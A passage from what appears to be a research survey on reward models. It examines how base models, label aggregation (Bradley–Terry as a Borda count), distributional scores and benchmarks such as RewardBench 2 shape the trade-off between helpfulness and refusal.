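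Ordinary preference data consists mainly of full answers to practical requests, so it contains little information about single words. Exhaustive token search therefore tests reward models where this explanation is most likely to hold. The researchers also ran an automated search for high-scoring answers of several words and saw similar themes, but that search produced only examples, not a measured comparison between base models.

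Conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness are different because thousands of labels in HH-RLHF address them directly. The LMArena experiment by Movva and colleagues, which swapped 1,000 labels, also suggests that a reward model's preference for or against refusals can change quickly when the labels concern refusals. Agency and communion do not correspond to helpfulness and harmlessness in any obvious way, so a slow change in the first pair is weak evidence about how quickly the second pair changes.

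Buyl and colleagues come closer to the needed comparison, since their Llama and Mistral reward models learned from the same labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each model reversed the annotators' priorities on about 16% of pairings. These similar totals don't rule out an influence of the base model, because the two models may have reversed different pairings. Their priority orders would be nearly identical if they reversed the same pairings, but would differ on about 32% of pairings if they reversed entirely different ones. Comparing the two models' orders directly would settle this.

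Benchmark scores cannot replace that comparison. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that a reward model's position on RewardBench only partly corresponds to its social preferences.

### Value trade-offs in language models during training

Several studies have tracked the values of language models that write answers during their training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied an everyday conflict between honesty and kindness. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The language model picks one of eight replies: four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

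From many such choices, the researchers estimated how the model weighs three aims:

value of a reply = a · information + b · kindness + c · impression made

The speaker's third aim is to seem honest or kind. People who want to be both informative and kind often choose an indirect reply like "not amazing", which conveys the verdict while saving face.

Murthy and colleagues tracked these weights in eight training runs, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both already trained to follow instructions), two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. As expected, training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness than training on UltraFeedback, whose labels are AI-generated. But Qwen placed more weight on information throughout, while Llama placed more on the impression made, and this difference remained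 with both datasets.

This closely resembles the pattern in Christian and colleagues' reward models, but the cause may be different. An assistant's answers depend on both the reward and the reference policy, so two assistants trained with the same reward can still differ if they start from different policies. This happened in half of the runs, the four that used reinforcement learning. All four took their scores from one existing reward model, ArmoRM, so the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama in those runs cannot have come from the reward model.

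A similar caution applies to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave language models a leaning towards the survey answers of Democrats or Republicans, then trained them further on various mixtures of the two. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, a balanced mixture left the original leaning almost intact. This follows from the formula for the optimised policy. Evenly split labels imply a reward margin of zero between two answers, which leaves their odds where the reference policy had them. An ideal reward model trained on the same labels would learn that zero margin and so have no leaning on those questions.

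In the same study, training language models on some of the survey questions moved their answers to other questions in the same direction, though less far. This is some evidence that the base model is not the only influence on answers about subjects the training data leaves out. On the questions the data did cover, how much a model exaggerated the mixture of opinions depended more on the sequence of training methods than on which of three base models was used.

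*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why preference data might do little to change the values a model learned in earlier training. The researchers estimated the stances that answers take on topics such as immigration and abortion, and found that the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF barely differ in stance. Further training on this data mostly left a language model's stances unchanged, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 percentage points. DPO shifted the stances much more when the researchers built pairs whose answers took opposite sides.

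Their results also raise doubts about pretraining as the main source of a model's values. The stances changed most during supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to imitate example answers. Training the same Llama model on one popular set of examples made it far more neutral on immigration, while training it on another made it more supportive. Developers often build reward models from language models that have already been through this stage, so part of what seems to come from pretraining may come from someone else's fine-tuning data. However, for agency and communion at least, the pretrained models already showed the split before any fine-tuning.

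## Sixth explanation: one score misstates how far annotators agree

Annotators often disagree about which value should take priority, though most of the explanations so far treat their priority as a single thing that a reward model learns or fails to learn. The model has to express their disagreement with one score per answer, which can lead to two separate errors. It can rank the answers as most annotators do but overstate how many of them agree, which is a failure of calibration. It can also average different people's rankings and arrive at an order that most of them reject.

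### Margins that overstate agreement

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the advice on finding a colleague's email address to the refusal. The margin that matches this split is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a reward model gives a margin of 3, that implies 95% prefer the advice. The advice scores higher in both cases, so the error doesn't change the model's accuracy or its win rates.

When a developer trains an assistant on the scores, a margin m multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(m/β), according to the formula for the optimised policy. With β = 0.5, the accurate margin multiplies the odds by 2.25 and the inflated one by about 403.

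If a model stretches every margin by the same factor, the developer can cancel the effect by raising β by that factor. Uneven stretching is harder to undo. Take two equally common kinds of conflict. In the first, 60% of annotators prefer the helpful answer, and in the second, 60% prefer the refusal. A reward model gives the majority's choice a margin of 3 in the first kind and 0.41 in the second. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the optimised assistant behaves like this:

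| How often the helpful answer wins | First kind | Second kind | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' choices | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Assistant trained on accurate margins | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| Assistant trained on uneven margins | 99.8% | 31% | 65% |

The reward model gives the higher score to the response most annotators prefer in both kinds of conflict, so comparing its priority order with theirs would show no difference. Yet the assistant favours helpfulness where the annotators are evenly divided. Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts avoids the problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

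Majority voting is one possible cause of uneven margins. Developers with several labels per pair often keep only the majority's choice. If 60% of people prefer an answer, it wins a vote among three annotators 65% of the time and a vote among 25 annotators 85% of the time. Combining a helpfulness dataset that has one label per pair with a safety dataset that has majority labels would therefore widen only the safety margins.

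The usual measure of calibration can fail to show that a reward model misstates how far annotators agree. Researchers group predictions by the probability the model implied and compare that probability with how often the predicted outcome occurred. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) did this for reward models on RewardBench 2. Accurate models tended to be well calibrated. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and precise instructions. But each question had one answer that counted as right, so the results show whether a model's confidence tracks correctness, not whether 60% confidence means that 60% of people agree.

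A model can also be well calibrated on average because opposite errors cancel out. The earlier model that did not distinguish slight risks from grave ones is perfectly calibrated by this measure, because its 73% matches the annotators' overall share of helpful choices.

### Whether margins shrink when people disagree

An ordinary reward model can reflect disagreement among annotators only by giving two answers similar scores. *Diverging Preferences* examines whether models do this, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict ratings on a five-point scale scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on which was better. The average gap was still 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie.

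The researchers also tested whether a small margin could identify the pairs that divided annotators. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen other pair. Single-score models reached 0.40 to 0.49, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not help. A small margin is ambiguous, since people may find two answers equally good or disagree sharply about which is better.

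*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) later reported similar evidence from open-ended requests, using 25 human ratings per example. The scores of reward models and AI judges matched the average human rating much less closely when raters disagreed. Reward models also gave clearly different scores to answers that people rated about equally.

However, much of this disagreement has little to do with weighing helpfulness against harmlessness. *Diverging Preferences* examined samples of the divisive pairs and traced more than 75% to matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. One answer complied and the other refused in only 5% of the MultiPref sample and 4% of the HelpSteer2 sample. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that MultiPref's annotators agreed completely about harmlessness in 87% of pairs, although many of those pairs presumably contain nothing harmful.

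When people do disagree about a refusal, AI systems may tend to favour one side. *Diverging Preferences* also covers pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness prompts on which annotators disagreed about whether to comply. An AI judge picked the complying answer in 68% of them and the refusal in 18%, and called the rest a tie. The judge consistently favoured helpfulness where the annotators had no such clear preference, but the experiment tested a judge that writes verdicts, not a reward model that gives scores.

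### How averaging overrules a majority

Now suppose annotators rank three answers to the email request: a full answer with the search advice, a cautious answer that offers to contact the colleague through their employer, and a refusal. Sixty per cent rank them in that order. The other 40% care more about privacy and rank the cautious answer first, then the refusal, then the full answer.

The full answer beats each of the others 60 to 40. The cautious answer beats the refusal every time, since both groups prefer it. If every pair comes up equally often, the cautious answer wins 70% of its comparisons, the full answer 60% and the refusal 20%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put the cautious answer 0.31 above the full answer and the refusal 1.24 below the full answer.

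| Comparison | Annotators | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer over cautious answer | 60% | 42% |
| Full answer over refusal | 60% | 78% |
| Cautious answer over refusal | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks the cautious answer first, although 60% of annotators prefer the full one. The majority preferences form a consistent order, unlike the circular preferences discussed under the second explanation, so single scores could represent them. But fitting the scores with the Bradley–Terry loss produces a different order.

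Training settles when the corrections from all the comparisons cancel out, which happens when the model predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must have more wins in total. The scores therefore follow the order of total wins, including wins over weak opponents.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this in general and identifies the rule as the Borda count, a voting method. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. For 100 annotators, the cautious answer gets 140 points, the full answer 120 and the refusal 40. The theorem covers any hidden context, the paper's term for something that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as who the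 annotator is or whether the task was to judge helpfulness or harm.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, the model can give any answer any score, and a small penalty on large scores makes the solution unique. The result in the example depends heavily on how often each pair is compared. If comparisons between the cautious answer and the refusal are less than a third as common as each of the other two kinds, the model ranks the full answer first instead. If the refusal never appears, the model learns the 60–40 preference exactly.

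The size of the majority matters too. When all comparisons are equally frequent, the cautious answer stays first until the larger group exceeds two-thirds of annotators. Lin and Brown's condition for a majority to impose its whole ranking gives the same threshold here, (3 − 1)/(3 + 0).

With two options, a Borda count always agrees with the majority. A reversal or a circular preference in HH-RLHF could therefore arise only across prompts that the model treats as alike, and the theorem does not show that this happens. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem directly on artificial data, and the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

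### Two standards from voting theory

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examine reward models by two standards from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their preferences:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the model should rank it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the model should adopt that ranking.

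The model in the email example meets the first standard, because it ranks the cautious answer above the refusal, but it fails the second. Ge and colleagues prove a worse result for linear reward models, in which a score is a weighted sum of fixed features. For Bradley–Terry training and a broad class of similar methods, they construct sets of annotators for whom the trained model fails both standards, even when every pair is compared equally often. Because the same weights score every answer, changing them to fit most comparisons better can lower the score of an answer that everyone prefers.

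The proof assumes that each annotator gives a complete ranking and that a linear score could represent it. A real reward model is linear only in its last layer, and training usually changes the features that layer receives. The theorem also shows only that failures are possible, without establishing that they are common.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which satisfies both standards. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes it as a combinatorial rule, so a developer cannot simply substitute it for the usual loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm developers can run and reports fewer violations than with linear Bradley–Terry models on both artificial and real preferences.

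### The case for averaging

A defender of Bradley–Terry training can reply that the cautious answer should come first. Every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank the full answer last. A developer who must give everyone the same assistant might reasonably prefer the compromise.

Whether the compromise is better depends on how much people care, which can't be read from their choices. Suppose the larger group values the full answer at 10, the cautious one at 9 and the refusal at 0, and the smaller group values the cautious answer at 10, the refusal at 5 and the full answer at 0. The cautious answer then averages 9.4 and the full one 6. But if the larger group values the full answer at 10, the cautious one at 1 and the refusal at 0, and the smaller group values the cautious answer at 10, the refusal at 9 and the full answer at 8, the full answer averages 9.2 and the cautious one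 4.6. Both sets of values lead to identical choices, so training a reward model on those choices cannot establish which answer is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone.

Majority rule can go wrong for the same reason. In the paper's example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Seeing the information would do them little harm, while low-income users may depend on it. Majority rule and the Borda count both rank leaving it out higher, which is the worse result.

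Voting theory offers no perfect alternative either. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses Arrow's theorem, which shows that with three or more options, no way of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count breaks this condition, since removing the refusal changed how the remaining options ranked.

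If I had to choose between the two readings, I would say the reversed order is defensible as a decision even though the score predicts wrongly.

The model implies that 58% of annotators prefer the cautious answer to the full one, when only 40% do. Developers usually don't choose the Borda count on purpose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of learning from preferences contains some rule for combining people's preferences, whether or not anyone has examined it. Here, the ranking of the other two answers also depends on how often refusals happen to appear in the data, which is hard to defend.

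Annotators can also gain under the Borda count by choosing insincerely. If the larger group pretended to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer, the full answer would win 60% of its comparisons, the refusal 50% and the cautious answer 40%. The group would get its first choice, but the model would rank the refusal above the cautious answer, even though everyone prefers the cautious answer to the refusal.

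### Scores with a spread

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In a common version, it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Such a model can represent the email example. It could give the full answer a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 1. The cautious answer and the refusal would have means of 0 and −0.05, both with a spread of 0.01. The full answer would then beat the cautious one 60% of the time and the refusal 62% of the time, and the cautious answer would nearly always beat the refusal.

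The spread in scores shows that annotators disagree but not whose priority should prevail, so the developer still has to choose how to rank the answers. Ranking by the mean gives the majority's order. Ranking by the 1st percentile of each range gives the minority's order, because the full answer then scores about −2.1, below even the refusal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this kind of cautious ranking on HH-RLHF. They used reward models to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving harmful help, and counted how often each one scored the harmful answer higher. Their categorical model spreads probability over a fixed set of scores.

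| Reward model and training pairs | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, ranked by lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model did worse than the standard one when ranking by its mean, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. That ranking reflects the developer's decision to weigh the worst case heavily, and the experiment does not show that the annotators would have made the same trade-off.

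The spreads did show that the data mixed two aims. In a version with means and spreads, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness pairs and 77% after training on harmlessness pairs, but only 53% after training on both. Real disagreement between the two sets of labels is therefore another possible explanation for the weaker scores that Tanwar and Atanasova found in mixed models.

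Distributional models are also somewhat better at finding divisive pairs, though still far from reliable. Those in *Diverging Preferences* scored 0.58 to 0.65 on the measure where single-score models reached at most 0.49, and the best version predicted preferences just as accurately.

Choices alone do not determine the size of the spreads. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. They prove that two coarse labels per answer solve this, one for whether it passes a low standard of quality and one for whether it passes a high standard. Suppose the standards are at 0 and 1. If an answer passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its mean and spread must both be 1. If it passes the low one only 69% of the time and the high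 one 50% as before, its mean is still 1 but its spread is 2.

Fang and colleagues' method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But those datasets lack such labels, so the researchers derived them from other reward models or AI judges. The resulting spreads may partly reflect how those systems score quality rather than how much people disagree.

Wang and colleagues drop the bell curve, which has only one peak and so fits poorly when people split into two groups. Their model refines random noise step by step into a possible rating, and repeating this many times produces a distribution. They compared these distributions with several people's ratings of the same answers, on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the average distance between the predicted and human distributions was 0.80 points, against 1.03 for a single predicted score. For correctness,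 the advantage was less clear, because using the same overall distribution for every answer did slightly better than the model on two of the three measures.

The model produced separate peaks for 63% of the answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the answers on which raters nearly agreed. A second peak is therefore only weak evidence that raters were divided.

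The distributions were more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of comparisons with the most uncertain outcome, accuracy rose from 81% to 88% for helpfulness and from 74% to 79% for harmlessness. A developer could ask people to judge the uncertain pairs. But a developer could also set aside the pairs that an ordinary reward model scores most closely, so it is unclear how much of this gain requires a distribution. Using the spread to penalise uncertain answers, while still ranking all of them, improved the choice among three answers by less than half a point.

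### Each rater's own scale

Some apparent disagreement comes from how people use a rating scale. One person gives a decent answer 80 out of 100 and another gives it 60, though both would choose it over the same alternatives. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after training by fitting a line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward score + offset

With few ratings per person, such lines fit noise. Raj therefore moves each person's slope and offset towards the average, and moves them further when that person's ratings are fewer or less consistent.

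For 1,394 people in PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100, or by 8.6%. On PluriHarms, it reduced the error by 9.7%. Adjusting the offset alone reduced the PRISM error by 7.5%, so most of the improvement came from learning that some people rate everything higher. But the offset cancels when the same person compares two answers, so only the slope can change the margin between them. The average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but a minority of users accounted for that improvement, and the loss on the typical pair hardly changed.

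The correction cannot fix a reversed priority, because a higher reward score still means a higher predicted rating as long as the slope is positive. Accuracy on pairs therefore stayed at exactly 68.34%. The method also needs at least five ratings per person, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. On some base models it failed badly when Raj applied it to coherence scores. Demographic data cannot replace individual ratings, because traits such as age, gender and education explained almost none of the differences between raters.

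### Judges that state a probability

Another remedy trains an AI judge to state what share of people would prefer an answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, rewarded a judge according to

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the probability the judge states, and y is 1 if the annotator chose that answer and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people prefer the answer, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average, while stating 95% earns only 0.64. The best strategy is to state the true share, even though each training label records a single choice.

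This reduced the mean squared error of a judge built on Gemma-2-9B from 0.126 to 0.076. With the same total number of labels, 50,000 pairs with one label each worked better than 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, though the training methods also differed. Developers may therefore not need many annotators per pair to learn how often people disagree.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler correction, did nearly as well. It divides all of a model's margins by one number, chosen to fit held-out labels, which corrects uniform stretching. It reduced the squared error to 0.084 and the calibration error from 0.129 to 0.083, slightly below the trained judge's 0.088. About two-thirds of the original calibration error therefore remained. Some of that is probably sampling noise, but the rest must come from margins that are wrong by different amounts on different pairs, which can shift the balance between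 principles.

The preferences in this experiment came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model playing various personas, so the judge learned to predict simulated disagreement. Li and colleagues also tested the judge on 1,000 pairs that three people had each judged. It matched the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test scored only the judge's verdicts, not whether people split 60–40 when the judge predicted they would.

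## What benchmarks and internal inspection reveal about priorities

To find out what a reward model favours, developers usually look up its score on a public benchmark and seldom count how often each value wins in conflict pairs. Some researchers look inside the model for features that raise or lower the scores it gives responses. Both methods find real faults, but two models with different priorities can get the same benchmark score, and a feature can affect the scores of responses without changing which response wins in any conflict pair.

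### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 work

The Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes its four parts: easy chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each of the 2,985 items has a right answer and a wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Many pairs came from existing test sets, such as correct and buggy versions of a program. The safety part contains requests that a model should refuse and others that it should answer.

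Some reward models scored as high as 95% on the original RewardBench, which left little room to compare them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions that people had typed to chatbots. Older benchmarks often reused prompts from tests of language models, so a reward model and an assistant might both have scored well just because they had been tuned to those prompts.

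In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the right one highest. Guessing therefore scores 25%. Good models also score lower than they would against a single wrong answer. A model that beats each wrong answer 90% of the time beats all three only 73% of the time, if these chances are independent.

The highest score in the paper's results is 84.1%, for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The last column breaks this score down.

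| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges both consider it accurate | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | It matches the most common solution, which the researchers then checked | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | It does not comply with the request | 96.7% |
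| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly different one | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | 81.2% |

The answers come from 20 language models, plus some that people wrote. This variety matters because Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model, or a closely related one, higher than other reward models do.

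Ties has its own scoring rule. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one. The gap between correct and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the best and worst correct answers. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.4 for green and 1.0 for brown meet both conditions. If green scores 1.2 instead, the order is still right but the second condition fails, because red and green are equally good answers 1.8 points apart, while green and brown are only 0.2 apart.

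Ties is a useful check for margins that are too large, but it covers only equally correct answers. When people split 60 to 40 between an answer and a refusal, the margin should be small but not zero, and no item in Ties has a target like that.

### Why a high average says little about priorities

The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so high scores in other domains can hide a low score on safety. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on the same combination of two preference datasets. The best model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averaged 73.3%, and the best built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.8%. But the Qwen-based model scored only 79.8% on safety, compared with 89.6% for the Llama-based one, so it preferred a compliant answer to a refusal about twice as often. This difference between base models matters more in practice than the preference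 for words of agency or communion that Christian and colleagues measured.

Even the separate domain scores reveal little about a reward model's priorities, because the benchmark's design removes most conflicts. In the domain for precise instructions, a poorly written answer might obey the rule while an excellent one breaks it, and Malik and colleagues point out that it isn't clear which should score higher. They therefore took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, to keep their quality similar, and dropped the rules that most damaged the writing. This makes the benchmark fairer, since each item needs a right answer that few people would dispute, but it also leaves out the cases that would show whether a reward model puts obedience or quality first.

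The safety domain does set helpfulness against harmlessness, but the correct answer is always the harmless one. Each item pairs one correct answer, which doesn't comply with the request, with three that do. A reward model that always scored refusals highest, even for innocent requests, would therefore get 100%. The original RewardBench could detect such a model because it included harmless requests containing alarming words. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness models nearly always failed on those.

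The right answers also reflect the benchmark makers' priorities, not those of the people who labelled a reward model's training data. In one item, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The right answer is a refusal that cites the risk of infection and scarring, and the three wrong answers explain how to build one. Many people would prefer a guide with advice on sterilisation, but none of the four excerpts printed in the paper is from such a guide. Malik and colleagues did try to avoid controversy by excluding some categories of request on which developers disagree.

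A low safety score can therefore mean that a reward model learned its annotators' preferences well, as the model Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena did.

In *Misaligned by Reward*, the first version of *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested seven models on 1,183 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. A reward model from Peking University's Beaver project preferred the safe answer only 14.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. But a model that could not tell them apart would score about 50%. This one distinguishes them well and prefers the unsafe ones. The Beaver developers trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm. If the tested model is the helpfulness model, as its name suggests, it may have learned exactly what its annotators were asked to judge.

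An accuracy score cannot distinguish these cases from a model that lost its annotators' priorities in training. It also doesn't show whose views a model reflects, and Elle found that reward models match the views of some demographic groups much less closely than those of others. Measuring accuracy against the annotators' own labels would settle whose answer counts as right, but the score would still be an average. In the made-up example with three principles, a model that agreed with 98.6% of the labels had reversed two of the annotators' priorities.

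### Benchmark scores and the assistants that result

A developer might accept all this and still use the benchmark if models with higher scores produced better assistants. Frick and colleagues tested this in 2024 with nine reward models that had done well on RewardBench. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the researchers paired its highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one to make a preference dataset. They then trained one assistant on each dataset, and visitors to Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) compared the nine assistants without knowing which was which.

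In the 12,190 votes, the assistants scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's rating scale, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. Training with four of the nine reward models therefore produced assistants no better than the original, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings.

The negative correlation is based on only nine models, all near the top of the leaderboard, where small differences in score mean little. The ratings also have 95% intervals of about ±10 points. The result is good evidence that RewardBench could not rank the best models in 2024, but weak evidence that a higher score does harm. A difference in priorities might explain part of the correlation, since RewardBench rewards some refusals and Arena visitors tend to vote against them. But Frick and colleagues removed unsafe prompts before training, so refusals were probably rare.

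*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduces a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which combines 16,038 human votes with questions that a program can check. Accuracy on the human votes best predicted the ratings people later gave to assistants trained with each reward model. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when accuracy was measured on a reward model's weakest categories of prompt instead of averaged across all of them. The paper suggests that an assistant in training will exploit any weakness in the reward model. The 0.80 is probably too optimistic, because it is the best result from many measures tested on the same nine models. The human votes also exclude conversations that a moderation tool flagged as harmful, so very few pairs could show how a reward model weighs help against harm.

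A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts its performance well in some uses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven test sets, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers. The test sets cover maths, coding, facts, reasoning, following instructions and general chat, so the correlation does not show which principle a reward model favours when principles conflict.

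The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same assistant, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 reward models. Three scored poorly and gave poor results, and the table shows the other 14. Before this training, the assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward model built on | Training prompts | RewardBench 2 score | Assistant's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
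| A Tulu model (9 models) | Similar to the assistant's | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| A Tulu model (2) | Different | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3) | Similar | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave the three worst results. Within the first row, a difference of 19 points on the benchmark made almost no difference to the assistant. The same pattern appeared on the original RewardBench. The harder prompts and the best-of-four format thus improved the measurement of accuracy but did not fix the mismatch with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its starting point with the assistant it trains, so developers should copy a leading model's training recipe rather than use the model itself.

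### A benchmark based on each user's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses individual users' criteria for a good answer instead of the benchmark makers'. It starts from 2,830 questions for which an existing dataset listed what the person asking wanted covered. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met those criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's criteria on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first kind about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. Both kinds scored above 4 for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

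In the main test, the models received the question and the answers but no information about the user. Gemini-3-Flash, acting as a judge, had the best result, 75.9% on questions about lifestyle. The best conventional reward model reached 75.0% on questions about society. Ma and colleagues attribute these surprisingly high scores to an overlap between personal criteria and what most people like. The quality ratings support this explanation, since the chosen answers scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher even on the general criteria.

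Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. When another model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. Similarly, in the rare-preference experiments, information about the user helped only some kinds of reward model.

Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark predicts the quality of the resulting assistants better than two earlier personalised benchmarks. Its rank correlations are 0.26 for picking the best of 16 answers and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for the earlier benchmarks. But they calculated these from six reward models, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The benchmark is more useful for showing that the people concerned can supply the standard. The same design could test whether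 a reward model keeps its annotators' priorities, if the annotators supplied the criteria and some of those criteria conflicted.

### Biases that cancel out in the total

The revised paper by Ghazaryan and Dönmez covers 27 models, five of them in detail, and includes a clear case of an average hiding a model's biases. The case uses StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with possible continuations. In 2,123 pairs, one continuation fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model chose the one that contradicts the stereotype in 49% of pairs, which looks almost perfectly neutral. By subject, however, the figure was 36% for gender, 42% for professions, 57% for race and 60% for religion.

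Another StereoSet comparison works like a conflict pair, because it sets a relevant but stereotypical continuation against one that avoids the stereotype but is unrelated to the context. Four of the five models scored the relevant continuation higher in 87% to 95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, scored the irrelevant one higher in 56%, so it ranked avoiding stereotypes slightly above relevance.

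That priority depended on the wording of the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant sentence in only about 13% of pairs. A researcher who used only one of the two prompts would have reported a firm priority order that the other prompt reversed. Win rates in any conflict dataset could be equally sensitive to wording, so they are worth measuring again with reworded prompts.

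Two tests of the same bias can also give conflicting results. WinoGender uses sentences that differ only in whether a person is "he", "she" or "they". ArmoRM showed no preference between the male and female versions, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference of the five models for gender stereotypes.

Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to be more accurate on safety, moral norms and ethics (a rank correlation of 0.80). Much of this correlation came from differences between dedicated reward models and language models trained directly on preferences. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation was 0.48, which could be due to chance. Higher-scoring models also avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but not gender stereotypes. These tests measure socially desirable preferences as the dataset makers defined them, so they don't show whether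 a bias came from the annotators or arose in training.

### Reward models with named parts

Benchmarks treat the reward model as a closed box. An alternative is to build one whose score is a sum of parts that people can read. ArmoRM, the model that supplied many of the labels in the Skywork collection, has 19 parts with names like helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Its developers trained each part to predict ratings from existing datasets. A small additional network reads the prompt and decides how much weight each part gets:

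score = g₁(x) · s₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · s₁₉(x, y)

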